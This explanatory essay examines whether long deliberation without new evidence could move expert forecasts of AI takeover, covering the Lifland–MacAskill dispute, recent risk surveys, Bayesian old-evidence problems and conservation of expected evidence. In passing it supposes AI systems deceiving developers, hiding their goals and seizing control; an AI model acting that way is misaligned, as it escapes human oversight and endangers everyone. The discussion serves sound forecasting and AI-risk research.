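# Could long deliberation without new evidence move expert forecasts of AI takeover far from where they start?

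## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a 50% credence in rain. Weather forecasters can check their credences against thousands of past days, but many other claims have no such record, and people still have to form a view on them. One such claim is that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will permanently take control from humanity, an outcome called AI takeover. Well-informed people's credences in takeover and related catastrophes range from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty.

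New evidence may eventually narrow that range, but how much of the disagreement comes from reasoning is a separate question. Suppose a group of capable people could learn nothing new about the world, but could think for as long as they liked about what humanity already knows. Would the probability they assign to AI takeover stay roughly where it began, or end up somewhere very different?

### The review that raised it

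The question comes from a book review. In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about why the very long-run future matters morally and how people today might improve it. In an endnote he put the probability of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%. Eli Lifland (2022), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that this was too low. His own estimate was 35%.

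Lifland reached 35% by multiplying six component probabilities, following a breakdown by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. His review at first gave 40%. Five days after he posted it, a reader multiplied the six numbers and got 35%. Lifland had missed a factor of 0.8, and he corrected the text. This is a very small example of a forecast changing because someone checked the reasoning, without any new evidence about AI.

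Lifland also wrote that he was 90% confident that 3% was too low. It is not obvious what this means. Whether or not AI systems take over this century, the outcome will not prove MacAskill's 3% right or wrong, because things with a 3% probability sometimes happen. Lifland called claims of this kind unresolvable and added an appendix explaining what he was 90% confident about.

### The definition

Lifland's definition uses an imagined ideal reasoning process. Being 90% confident that 3% is too low means thinking there is a 90% chance that this process, carried out in today's world with today's evidence, would end with a best guess above 3%. He sketched one version of the process but left its exact form open to debate.

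The group consists of many very reasonable people, 100 for example, and many domain experts. Lifland had in mind generalist forecasters with a great track record as the reasonable people. He required the experts to have a "scout mindset", meaning roughly that they care more about finding out what is true than about defending a position. It is unclear from his wording whether the 100 includes the experts or only the generalists.

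Time then stops for everyone else, so no laboratory releases a new system, no government passes a law, and no other news reaches the group. The members have a very long time to think, for example 1,000 years. They may deliberate about the evidence they already have but may not gather more, for instance by doing AI research in the room.

At the end, the group gives one number, its "aggregated best guess" (the final estimate). Lifland did not say how the members should produce it. They might all agree on one figure, or they might still disagree and take the median or mean.

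In the review, the 35% is Lifland's credence about the world, while the 90% is his credence about where the group's final estimate would fall. The 90% leaves a 10% chance of a final estimate of 3% or less, so Lifland was giving roughly that chance to a large drop in his own number. A fall from 35% to 3% would shrink the odds (the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation) by a factor of about 17. Elsewhere in the review, he wrote that he could see himself ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% "on further reflection and discussion".

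Two details limit what we can conclude from the exchange with MacAskill. First, "today's evidence" meant the evidence of September 2022, and a group that started now would have four more years of AI development to consider. Second, MacAskill may not have been trying to guess the final estimate. Lifland noted, after talking to people who read his draft, that MacAskill's figures seemed closer to independent impressions, the views a person holds before adjusting for others' disagreement.

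### The dispute in the comments

Commenters on Lifland's review argued about where the group would end up. Lukas Finnveden, while correcting a side remark in the definition, wrote that such a group could easily finish much closer to 0% or 100% than anyone can justify today. Two months later, William Kiely asked whether the members could look for new arguments about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) or whether a new argument would count as new evidence. If new arguments were allowed, he thought, the group's forecasts could become much better than any that exist now, and its final estimate would be more likely to land much lower or much higher than 35%. In that case, 90% confidence that 3% is too low might be too high, even if 35% was a reasonable estimate for Lifland.

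Lifland answered that he did mean to allow new arguments. He was more sceptical than Kiely that the estimate would converge much closer to 0% or 100%, because he saw "a ton of effectively irreducible uncertainty" in forecasting something as complex as AI takeover. Irreducible uncertainty is uncertainty that would remain however long someone thought about the present evidence.

Kiely agreed that there was a great deal of uncertainty, but replied that 35% might not measure it. Other strong forecasters had looked at much the same evidence and reached very different numbers. Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Soares put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, while Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Presumably they had thought of considerations that Lifland had not, and in 1,000 years the group would find those too. Lifland's 35% could then reflect his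 own ignorance more than how uncertain the outcome really is. Kiely ended less firmly than he began. On reflection, 90% no longer seemed that high to him, and he claimed only that a much more confident final estimate, in either direction, "wouldn't surprise" him.

The example of Soares and Kokotajlo is weaker than it looks. Lifland had read all the reviews of Carlsmith's report and found those two the most compelling, so his 35% already took their arguments into account. The spread among forecasters is harder to dismiss. MacAskill's 3% and Soares's 77% differ by a factor of about 108 in odds, so wherever the group ended, at least one of them would have started more than a factor of ten away. The margin is thin, and MacAskill's 3% was a round figure. Even if individuals moved that far, a group whose members started all along the range between them might still finish near its own starting average.

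Lifland asserted that most of the uncertainty was irreducible but did not argue for this in the thread. Neither he nor Kiely gave a probability for how far the estimate would move.

### Agreement, distance and extremity

Deliberation could have three effects that are easily confused. The members might come to agree, the group's estimate might move far from its starting value, or the estimate might become extreme, which can be taken to mean below 1% or above 99%. A reasonable threshold for "far" is a tenfold change in odds, which from 35% means a fall to about 5% or a rise to about 84%.

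Each of these can happen without the other two. In the invented cases below, the group's estimate is the mean of its members' credences.

| What happens | Members at the start | Members at the end | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | half at 20%, half at 50% | all at 35% | 35%, then 35% |
| A far move only | half at 20%, half at 50% | half at 2%, half at 8% | 35%, then 5% |
| An extreme estimate only | half at 0.5%, half at 2.5% | half at 0.2%, half at 1.4% | 1.5%, then 0.8% |

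In the top row, the members fully resolve their disagreement, but the group's estimate does not change. In the middle row, the odds fall tenfold, while the two halves of the group stay about as far apart in odds as before. In the bottom row, the estimate drops below 1%, but the odds fall by less than half, and the members disagree more than before.

From a starting estimate of 35%, an extreme estimate would also be a far one, since reaching 1% means dividing the odds by 53 and reaching 99% means multiplying them by about 184. But an estimate can be far from 35% without being extreme. Kiely and Lifland may therefore have been partly addressing different questions, because Kiely's claim was about distance from 35% and Lifland's answer was about nearness to 0% or 100%. A final estimate of 84%, which is within Lifland's own range of 10% to 90%, would count as a far move but still leave about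 one chance in six that no takeover happens, which is a good deal of uncertainty after 1,000 years of thought.

They hardly discussed agreement among forecasters, and a single aggregated number would not show whether the forecasters agreed. A final estimate of 50% could come from 100 people who each put the chance at 50%, or from two groups of 50 who are nearly certain of opposite answers and have failed to persuade each other.

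### Where people start now

How far the group could move depends on where it starts, which Lifland did not specify. Surveys published in 2026 give some idea of the possible starting points.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round, the median answer to the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the latest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks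 people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from.

Lifland's definition leaves open how to average the group's forecasts. If these researchers were the group, its starting value would be 10% using the median or 18% using the mean, which a minority of high answers pulls up. Using the mean instead of the median about doubles the odds.

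People who work on catastrophic risk start with higher forecasts. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers noted that such a sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that the risk was worth devoting their careers to, and critics complained that the guest list came mostly from one intellectual circle.

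The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 round, which included a question about AI-related mass death, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The experts' median forecast for 2100 was five times higher in the rapid case than in the slow one.

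| Who answered | Outcome in the question | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

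People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard University started higher still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, asked before the event, fell in the 40% to 60% band. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of "doom", which range from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety.

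Moving far means something different for each of these groups. A tenfold change in odds would take a forecast of 10% down to about 1% or up to about 53%, and a forecast of 25% down to about 3% or up to about 77%.

### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

None of the three surveys in the table asked specifically about AI takeover. They asked about outcomes that overlap with it, but a person can give those outcomes and takeover very different probabilities without contradiction.

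AI takeover means that AI systems gain control, while extinction means that every human being dies. Takeover may or may not lead to extinction, and AI could also cause extinction without taking over, for instance if people used it to build a weapon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that if AI systems did take over, human extinction within the next 300 years would be only about 25% likely, though he expected about half of the people then alive to die. Buck Shlegeris, also an AI safety researcher, mostly agrees with that guess, and in 2026 he put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35%. Together, those numbers would put his estimate of the chance of extinction from such a takeover at about 9%. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade, according to the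 L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If Hubinger shared Greenblatt's guess about what follows a takeover, he would have to think takeover somewhat more likely than Shlegeris does, even though his 10% looks much lower than Shlegeris's 35%.

Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three terms. It usually means extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so it depends partly on what one thinks a good future is. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover could still be far apart on the chance of existential catastrophe, because they disagree about how good a world run by AI systems would be. MacAskill stressed in his book that some takeovers would leave humans alive, that AI agents would carry on civilisation, and that it is an open question how good or bad their civilisation would be. Lifland accepted that not every takeover means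 extinction but thought this mattered little in practice. He was 90% confident that more than nine in ten misaligned takeovers would either cause extinction or have practically the same effect by destroying humanity's potential. His 35% figure is for takeovers that are also existential catastrophes. It includes a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and without that factor his figure for takeover alone is about 37%.

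Researchers also differ on which outcomes count. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the human population below one million. An AI takeover that left two billion people alive and productive under permanent AI rule would not qualify. Under the institute's 2026 question, an AI-related disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count even if people stayed in charge throughout.

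People can also interpret the same wording differently. One summit attendee would not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences, on reflection, kept a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third got most of their probability from the side effects of technological change, such as nuclear war after civilisation breaks down. The figures closest to Lifland's question are still those for takeover itself: his own 35%, Shlegeris's 35% for a much shorter period, and the 25% by 2100 that Samotsvety's forecasters reached together in September 2022, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI.

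## What counts as new evidence, and what is only argument?

How far the group could move depends partly on what its members are allowed to do during their 1,000 years. If they could only talk, they would have to work with the considerations they thought of. If they could also build and test AI systems, they might find out much of what people today most want to know. Lifland's rule, which he wrote quickly in reply to a comment, falls somewhere between these two cases.

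### How Lifland came to ban research

Lifland's definition did not at first forbid research. The day after Lifland posted the review, Finnveden pointed out that 100 people with 1,000 years could make a lot of progress on the important questions. For example, they could work on alignment research agendas themselves to predict whether those agendas would succeed. Lifland replied that he had not thought of this. He leaned towards disallowing it, but worried that it would be hard to say what counted as work on a research agenda.

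After thinking a little more, he added the sentence that bars new evidence. Under it, for example, the members may not do "object-level work on AI" to better understand when advanced AI will arrive. He thought this was still a bit vague, but better than leaving it out. Two months later, he told Kiely that new arguments were allowed, and again described the line as fuzzy.

The ban and the permission conflict, because much alignment research consists of arguments. Someone can sketch a way of training an AI system, look for ways it could go wrong and then repair the sketch without observing anything. Lifland added his sentence to rule out what Finnveden had described, but by allowing new arguments he permitted much of it. The example in his sentence doesn't resolve the conflict, because it is about forecasting when AI will arrive, not about making it safe.

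### A test, and where it works

One possible rule is that the group may use any result that someone could have derived from information available when time stopped.

The test allows inference but forbids discovery, two ways of gaining knowledge of the world that the philosophers Beisbart and Norton (2012) distinguish in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*. Discovery requires contact with the world, through observation or experiment. Inference draws conclusions from what people already know, in a way that preserves truth or makes the conclusion very probable. It can still teach people something, since they may not have known the conclusion before.

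"Available" has to mean that somebody had recorded or remembered the information. Otherwise the test would allow almost anything. For example, if the laws of physics and the position of every particle determined the future, the answer to the takeover question would already follow from facts that existed when time stopped, even though nobody had recorded or remembered them.

The group could produce a new argument about takeover or a mathematical proof without new evidence. It could also produce a new analysis of published data, as long as it has the data. Lifland did not say whether the room contains a library or a computer, which could matter a lot because few people memorize tables of test results.

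When one member shares a fact that the others do not know, it is new evidence for them. Whether deliberation without new evidence allows this depends on whose evidence counts. Lifland wrote of "our current evidence", while Kiely wrote of "humanity's current evidence". Taken literally, Kiely's version would give the group every unpublished result held inside AI companies, even if no member had worked at one. Counting only what all the members already knew would make it pointless to invite experts. The most workable reading is that the group may use anything that at least one member knew at the start. Sharing such facts can move a group further than any one member's evidence would.

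### Where thinking produces observations

Learning that a respected colleague disagrees is harder to classify as evidence or argument. People do treat each other's opinions as data. When Lifland discussed Carlsmith's report with other Samotsvety forecasters, he expected them to be very sceptical. But almost all seemed to put the chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. He shifted his view somewhat as a result, though he warned against giving generalists' opinions too much weight.

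If the colleague already disagreed when time stopped, her disagreement is just another fact that one member knew and can share. But if she changes her mind in year 500, the others learn of something that happened during the deliberation. They could perhaps have worked out her reasons from the shared evidence, but not that those reasons would persuade her. A strict reader could call this new evidence about a person. Any usable version of the rule still has to allow it, because people cannot deliberate together without finding out what the others think.

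Designing an alignment method on paper counts as argument, but it has a similar problem. Members could show, for instance, that a method would keep AI systems honest if trained networks had a certain property. The group may not be able to work out from what it already knows whether real networks have that property, so the paper result would often be conditional.

But the group would also learn how hard the problem is for people. If 100 capable researchers solve it in three years, people outside have a decent chance of solving it too, but if it takes 600 years, the solution may come far too late for anyone else. Nobody could calculate how long it would take from the information available at the start without doing the work. Finnveden suggests that the group work on research agendas just to predict their success, and this work would therefore be partly an experiment on the group's own members.

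### The problem of old evidence

Kiely's question, whether a new argument would count as new evidence, is closely related to the problem of old evidence in the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980 against Bayesians, who hold that rational degrees of belief, or credences, obey the laws of probability.

On the standard Bayesian account, as *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* sets it out, a piece of evidence E confirms a theory T for some person if that person's credence in T given E is higher than their credence in T alone. Bayes' theorem gives the credence in T given E:

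P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

Suppose the person already knows E. Then P(E) is 1, and so is P(E | T). The formula reduces to P(T | E) = P(T), so E cannot confirm T.

Scientists often treat facts that are already known as evidence for a new theory. Copernicus argued for his theory from observations that astronomers had made over many centuries, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published. In 1915, Einstein became more confident in his new theory of gravity when he found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had been known for more than half a century.

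Daniel Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit and already had his theory, and then learned that the theory implied the orbit. The usual Bayesian framework cannot represent learning a logical relation like this, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a rational person is already certain of every logical truth. Garber thought this assumption was absurd, because it makes it irrational not to know the smallest prime number above one million, but not irrational to be unsure how many books the Library of Congress holds.

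Garber's solution was to model only the claims that matter to the problem at hand. He treated "T implies E" as a separate claim with its own credence and ignored its inner structure. The only special requirement is that someone who is certain of both T and "T implies E" must also be certain of E. Garber proved that a person can meet this requirement, have coherent credences (ones that no set of bets could turn into a guaranteed loss in every situation the model includes), and still be unsure about nearly every claim of this kind. When the person finds a proof that T implies E, they update on it as they would on an observation.

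As an example with invented numbers, suppose the members are 50% confident that what people already know about AI training implies that advanced systems will hide their goals. They put takeover at 60% if it does imply this and at 10% if it does not, so their overall credence is 35%. A sound argument for the implication would raise that credence to 60%, and showing that the implication fails would lower it to 10%. Either way, the estimate would move by a fair amount, though less than tenfold in odds, without anyone observing anything new about AI.

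So a new argument can have the same effect on a credence as new evidence, and Lifland's rule therefore has to distinguish the two by where the information came from. Garber's proof shows that a person can be coherently unsure about logical relations, but it doesn't supply the 50%, the 60% or the 10%.

Garber also warns that if someone builds a theory specifically to account for a known fact, its success in doing so should not raise anyone's confidence in it, because they knew from the start that it would fit. This matters for the group because, after a century or two in the room, the members would know the record of AI development by heart and would devise most of their new theories with that record in mind. They would have no fresh results to check the theories against. A theory devised for another reason but found to fit the record would deserve more weight.

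### Possibilities that nobody had considered

Ian Hacking suggested a more modest standard of rationality in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). He pointed out that someone may know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the other because they have never put the two together. He proposed treating something as possible for a person unless that person knows it is false. On this view, someone can reasonably give each of the ten options for a distant digit of pi a credence of 10%, even though only one is logically possible. Calculating the digit then removes possibilities, much as looking something up would.

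Hacking's and Garber's approaches both deal with claims a person has already thought of. Over 1,000 years the members would also come up with possibilities no one had thought of before. Philosophers call this awareness growth, and it is less clear how people should adjust their credences in response.

Suppose the group sees two routes to takeover. It gives 20% to AI systems deceiving their developers, 15% to a government losing control of military systems, and 65% to no takeover. Then a member thinks of a third route, and the group gives it 10%. A simple rule is to cut each of the earlier probabilities by a tenth, which keeps their proportions the same. They fall to 18%, 13.5% and 58.5%, and the total for takeover rises from 35% to 41.5%.

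Richard Bradley defends a rule of this kind in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not always require it, because a new possibility can also change how plausible the old ones look. In the example, thinking about the third route might reveal that a safeguard against deception does not work. The 20% should then rise relative to the 15%. Steele and Stefánsson seem right, so one new idea could change the estimate by more than the credence the group gives to that idea.

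Under Lifland's rule, awareness growth counts as argument because it requires no new observation. It could also move the forecasts significantly, though the members could not say beforehand what new possibilities they would think of. At best, they could reserve some credence for routes to takeover, and ways of avoiding it, that they had not yet imagined.

### Are computer simulations arguments or experiments?

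Suppose the members write a program that simulates a race between AI companies, including chance events, and run it a million times. The results may well surprise them, but would those results count as new evidence?

Beisbart and Norton would answer no. Their argument is about Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to reach a result. One of their examples estimates π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of x between 0 and 1. In one series of runs, 100 values gave 0.8163 and 10,000 gave 0.7851.

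Beisbart and Norton argue that a simulation using random numbers is a series of small inferences, though it can look like an experiment because nobody knows in advance which numbers will come up. The researcher learns nothing from the numbers about whatever produced them. A roulette wheel, a Geiger counter and a deterministic program that imitates randomness would all give nearly the same final answer. A further argument shows that the average of many values is very probably close to the truth.

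Others disagree. Michael Dietrich reported that geneticists who used Monte Carlo simulations thought of them as much the same as ordinary experiments. Paul Humphreys placed the method between experiment and ordinary numerical calculation, and called it "numerical experimentation". Frederick Suppe and a different Norton went further, writing that simulation modelling "is just another form of experimentation" (quoted in Beisbart 2017, *Are computer simulations experiments?*).

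Surprise is weak support for these views. As Beisbart and Norton point out, most people do not know the square root of 234,398 until they work it out, and working it out is not an experiment in the scientific sense. In the simulated race, everything the program contains about companies and governments comes from its authors. A million runs can show the members what their assumptions imply, which may be very useful, but not whether real companies behave that way. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* also counts choosing the model and justifying the conclusions drawn from its output as parts of a simulation study. The group would have to do both by judgement, with no new observations to correct it.

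A simulation of this kind therefore passes the test. The group would be allowed to run it, if it had a computer.

### Training a small AI model

Training a small AI model on existing text seems at first like the same kind of case. The network's starting values, the text and the training procedure are all fixed, and every step is arithmetic, though in practice rounding on parallel chips can make two runs differ slightly. Given enough time, someone could work out the trained network and its answer to any question by hand, so in that sense the result was derivable before anyone trained the model.

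If 100 people each did one addition or multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, they would do about 100 billion in 1,000 years. By a common rule of thumb, training a very small language model, with ten million adjustable numbers and 200 million words or word fragments of text, takes more than 100,000 times as many. At the same pace, one person could do the 10,000-value estimate of π/4 in about a month.

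Size alone cannot settle the matter, though. Beisbart and Norton deny that an argument has to be short enough for a human to follow. They mention Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems. Twelve referees examined the proof over four years and could not confirm all of it. If the rule excluded training runs because nobody can follow every step, it would also exclude Hales's proof.

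Beisbart's later paper suggests a better reason for treating training runs differently. He holds that an activity is an experiment only if a person intervenes on a system, observes that same system, and does both mainly to learn how it behaves. A potter who shapes clay and watches it mainly to make a pot is not experimenting. In Beisbart's view, a cosmologist who simulates galaxy formation is not experimenting either, because she does not intervene on the galaxies and does not observe the computer hardware to learn about it.

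A researcher who trains a small model on dishonest examples, then checks whether it lies about other things, seems to meet all three conditions. She intervenes on the model, observes it, and wants to know how it behaves. Unlike the cosmologist's program, which stands in for galaxies, the trained model is itself an example of what she is studying. Concluding that much larger models would behave the same way requires a further inference, as generalizing from any small sample does.

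So the result of a training run is derivable in principle, but people learn it by experiment. The test fails here because it depends only on whether someone could have calculated the result. It also conflicts with Lifland's wording, since training a model to see what happens is a very clear example of object-level work on AI.

Questioning an existing AI model raises the same difficulty, although a single answer takes much less calculation. The answer follows from the model's stored numbers, the question, and some random choices, so it passes the test if the group has a copy of the model. If only a company has the stored numbers, the group could not derive the answer.

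Whether a model's answer counts as new evidence also depends on why a member is asking. If she asks for arguments about takeover, the others can judge them on their merits, and it matters little that a machine wrote them. If she invents a situation to test whether the model will deceive its user, she is running an experiment on it, and the result is new evidence.

### Three versions of the rule

No single line fits both Lifland's ban and his permission for new arguments, so it is more useful to consider three versions.

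Under a strict version of "no new evidence", the members share what they know and reason about it in steps they can check by hand. They may not do research on AI, even on paper. This is close to Lifland's first reaction to Finnveden. Under a middle version, they may derive anything they can from the information they started with, using computers if necessary, but may not train or question AI systems. This is probably closest to Lifland's final view. Under a permissive version, they may run any computation on information that already existed, including training runs.

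| Activity | Strict | Middle | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new argument about takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A proof | If members can check it by hand | Yes | Yes |
| A fact that only one member knew | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh analysis of published data | If members can check it by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Learning that a colleague disagrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A computer simulation | No | Yes | Yes |
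| Designing an alignment method on paper | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a small AI model | No | No | Yes, on existing data |
| Questioning an existing AI model | No | No | Yes, if the group has a copy |

Even under the strict version, a forecast could move far. Lifland's 35% is the product of six components between 75% and 95%. If argument alone persuaded the group to lower each component by a little over a quarter of its value (from 80% to about 58%, for example), the product would fall to 5%. A large move upward would be harder, since the six would have to average about 97% for the product to reach 84%.

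The members might also reject the breakdown itself. A commenter called titotal warned that a consistent bias would compound across the six steps. If each component were twice as high as it should be, the product would be 64 times too high. Lifland was more worried that the product could come out too low, because every step has to happen and people are reluctant to give high probabilities. He suggested breaking the problem down in several ways and trying to reconcile the results, which the group could do under any of the three versions.

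The middle version adds progress on alignment theory. One of the six probabilities Lifland multiplies is a 75% chance that it will be much harder to build AI systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. If centuries of work on paper lowered this to 10% and left the other five unchanged, the product would fall to about 4.7%, an elevenfold drop in odds. If the work instead raised it to 100%, the product would rise only to about 47%. Results on paper probably would not justify either change, because they would depend so much on assumptions about real networks.

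Under the permissive version, a group with enough computing power could settle much of this by building advanced AI systems and seeing whether it could control them. If the group lowered the same component to 1%, the product would be about 0.5%, which is both extreme and far from its starting forecast. If it instead became certain that advanced AI is feasible this century and that alignment is hard, the product would be about 58%. These figures hold the other components fixed, although a discovery about how capable AI systems can become would probably change several at once. The group would still have to predict how outside companies and governments will behave, which it could not learn by training models.

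## Can you expect your own forecast to move by thinking alone?

Under any of the three versions of the rule, argument could move a 35% forecast a long way. A forecaster knows this before she starts deliberating. If she suspects that 1,000 years of thought would lower her forecast, why hasn't she lowered it already?

Probability theory gives a partial answer. A forecaster can expect her forecast to change, even by a lot, and she can think a fall more likely than a rise. But the average of all the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal her credence today. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

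### Where the rule comes from

Let T be the claim that AI takes over, and suppose the deliberation will end in exactly one of several ways, D1, D2 and so on. In D1 the members might find a convincing argument that AI systems will hide their goals, and in D2 they might refute it. The law of total probability then gives:

P(T) = P(D1) × P(T | D1) + P(D2) × P(T | D2) + …

The left side is her credence today. On the right, P(T | D1) is the credence she now thinks she should have in takeover if the deliberation ended in D1. If she would adopt that credence, and likewise for the other endings, the right side is the average of her possible final credences. The invented example about hidden goals in the previous section followed this rule, since a 50% chance of ending at 60% and a 50% chance of ending at 10% average to 35%, where the members began.

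A bet shows what goes wrong otherwise. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AI takes over. At 35%, she thinks $35 is a fair price and will sell one for that. If she also expects her credence to average 45% after she has thought about it, she expects to value the same ticket at $45 later, so by her own reckoning she is selling it too cheaply. (Nobody could easily collect on such a ticket, but the inconsistency is there whether or not it pays.)

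The rule applies only if the forecaster trusts the deliberation. Someone who expects to drink heavily this evening can predict that by midnight she will be more confident in her driving, but she shouldn't become more confident now. Similarly, someone who expected centuries of isolation to make the group paranoid would have no reason to match her credence to the estimate she expects the group to reach. The final estimate in Lifland's definition is also the group's rather than his own, so the rule carries over only if he would adopt the group's figure if he learned it. Lifland more or less built that trust into the definition by calling the process "ideal".

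### Finnveden's correction

In the first version of his appendix, Lifland drew a wrong conclusion from this kind of reasoning. He wrote that whenever he called one of MacAskill's figures too high or too low, MacAskill must himself have 50% confidence in that claim. That would follow only if a person's present credence had to be the median of the credences they might end up with, but the rule is that it should be the average. MacAskill could therefore think his figure was probably too low without having to raise it.

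Finnveden gave the counterexample that a credence of 3% is consistent with a 90% chance that the ideal process ends near 0% and a 10% chance that it ends at 30%, because a tenth of 30% is 3%. MacAskill would then be 90% confident that his own figure was too high, and would give only 10% to Lifland's claim that it was too low. He would still have no reason to change it, because the possible rise would be nine times as large as the possible fall, which offsets its lower probability. Lifland agreed two minutes later and added a note to the text saying his remark was wrong.

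Finnveden thought that credences close to 0% would typically have this lopsided shape, but the rule doesn't require it. A credence of 3% would also fit a 90% chance of ending at 3.3% and a 10% chance of ending at 0.3%, in which case a small rise would be likely. Under the rule, a possible rise must be balanced by a possible fall, so someone who is sure her forecast will not fall must also be sure that it will not rise.

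Given this correction, Lifland can be 90% confident that 3% is too low and MacAskill 90% confident that it is too high without either being inconsistent.

### How likely can a large move be?

The rule also limits how much probability a person can give to a large move. Suppose someone at 35% thinks there is a chance c that she will end at 90% or higher. Even if every other outcome were 0%, her average final credence would be at least c × 90%. The average has to be 35%, so c can be at most 35/90, or about 39%.

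To bound falls, we can apply the same argument to the probability of no takeover, which starts at 65%. If the forecast of takeover ends at 3% or lower, the forecast of no takeover ends at 97% or higher, so the chance of a fall that large is at most 65/97, or about 67%.

| Starting credence | Final credence | Highest chance she can give it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3% or lower | 67% |
| 35% | 5% or lower | 68% |
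| 35% | 84% or higher | 42% |
| 35% | 90% or higher | 39% |
| 10% | 1% or lower | 91% |
| 10% | 35% or higher | 29% |
| 3% | 35% or higher | 8.6% |

The limits are lopsided. Someone who shares Lifland's 35% can think it more likely than not that she will end up at MacAskill's 3% or below, but someone who shares MacAskill's 3% can give at most an 8.6% chance to ending up at Lifland's 35% or above. A very low forecast therefore commits a person to thinking she is unlikely ever to raise it much, which people who give such forecasts may not notice. A person at 0.01%, the top of the range that LeCun has given for "doom", can allow at most one chance in a thousand that any amount of honest thought would bring her to 10%. Very high forecasts carry a similar commitment, and someone at Yampolskiy's 99.9% can allow at most one chance in 500 of ever coming down to 50%.

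These limits apply to what someone can consistently expect, and they don't prevent a large move. They also apply to each row separately. For example, a person at 35% could give about a 62% chance to ending at 5% and a 38% chance to ending at 84%. She would then be certain that her credence will move far, by at least a factor of ten in odds. So the rule cannot by itself settle the dispute between Kiely and Lifland.

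Lifland's 90% confidence that 3% is too low assumes that thinking probably wouldn't settle the matter completely. Suppose it would, so that his final estimate had to be 0% or 100%. Starting from 35%, he would have to give 100% a 35% chance and 0% a 65% chance, so he could be only 35% confident that 3% is too low. To be 90% confident, he has to assume that most of the outcomes that would be 0% in this case would instead stop somewhere above 3%. For example, if thinking would either settle the matter or leave his estimate unchanged, he could give at most about a 15% chance to its being settled.

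This supports Kiely's doubt about the 90%. If long thought would bring the group close to certainty, 90% is too high for someone at 35%. This conclusion needs no further argument about AI.

### The size of the move

The same rule gives an exact relation between how far a person should expect to move and how much doubt she expects to lose. A convenient measure of doubt is p(1 − p), where p is her credence. It is zero at 0% and 100%, and highest at 50%, where it is 0.25. At 35% it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.

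Let q be the credence she finishes with, and write E[ ] for the average over the outcomes she thinks possible. Because the average of q is p, the expected squared move is:

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

Since q² is the same as q − q(1 − q), the average of q² is p − E[q(1 − q)]. Putting this into the first line gives:

E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

The expected squared move equals her current doubt minus the doubt she expects to have left. Its square root, the root-mean-square move, is a typical move that gives large moves more weight than a simple average would.

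| Share of doubt removed, starting at 35% | Typical move | An example that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 percentage points | Equal chances of 30% and 40% |
| 10% | 15 percentage points | Equal chances of 20% and 50% |
| 50% | 34 percentage points | Equal chances of 1% and 69% |
| 100% | 48 percentage points | 65% chance of 0%, 35% chance of 100% |

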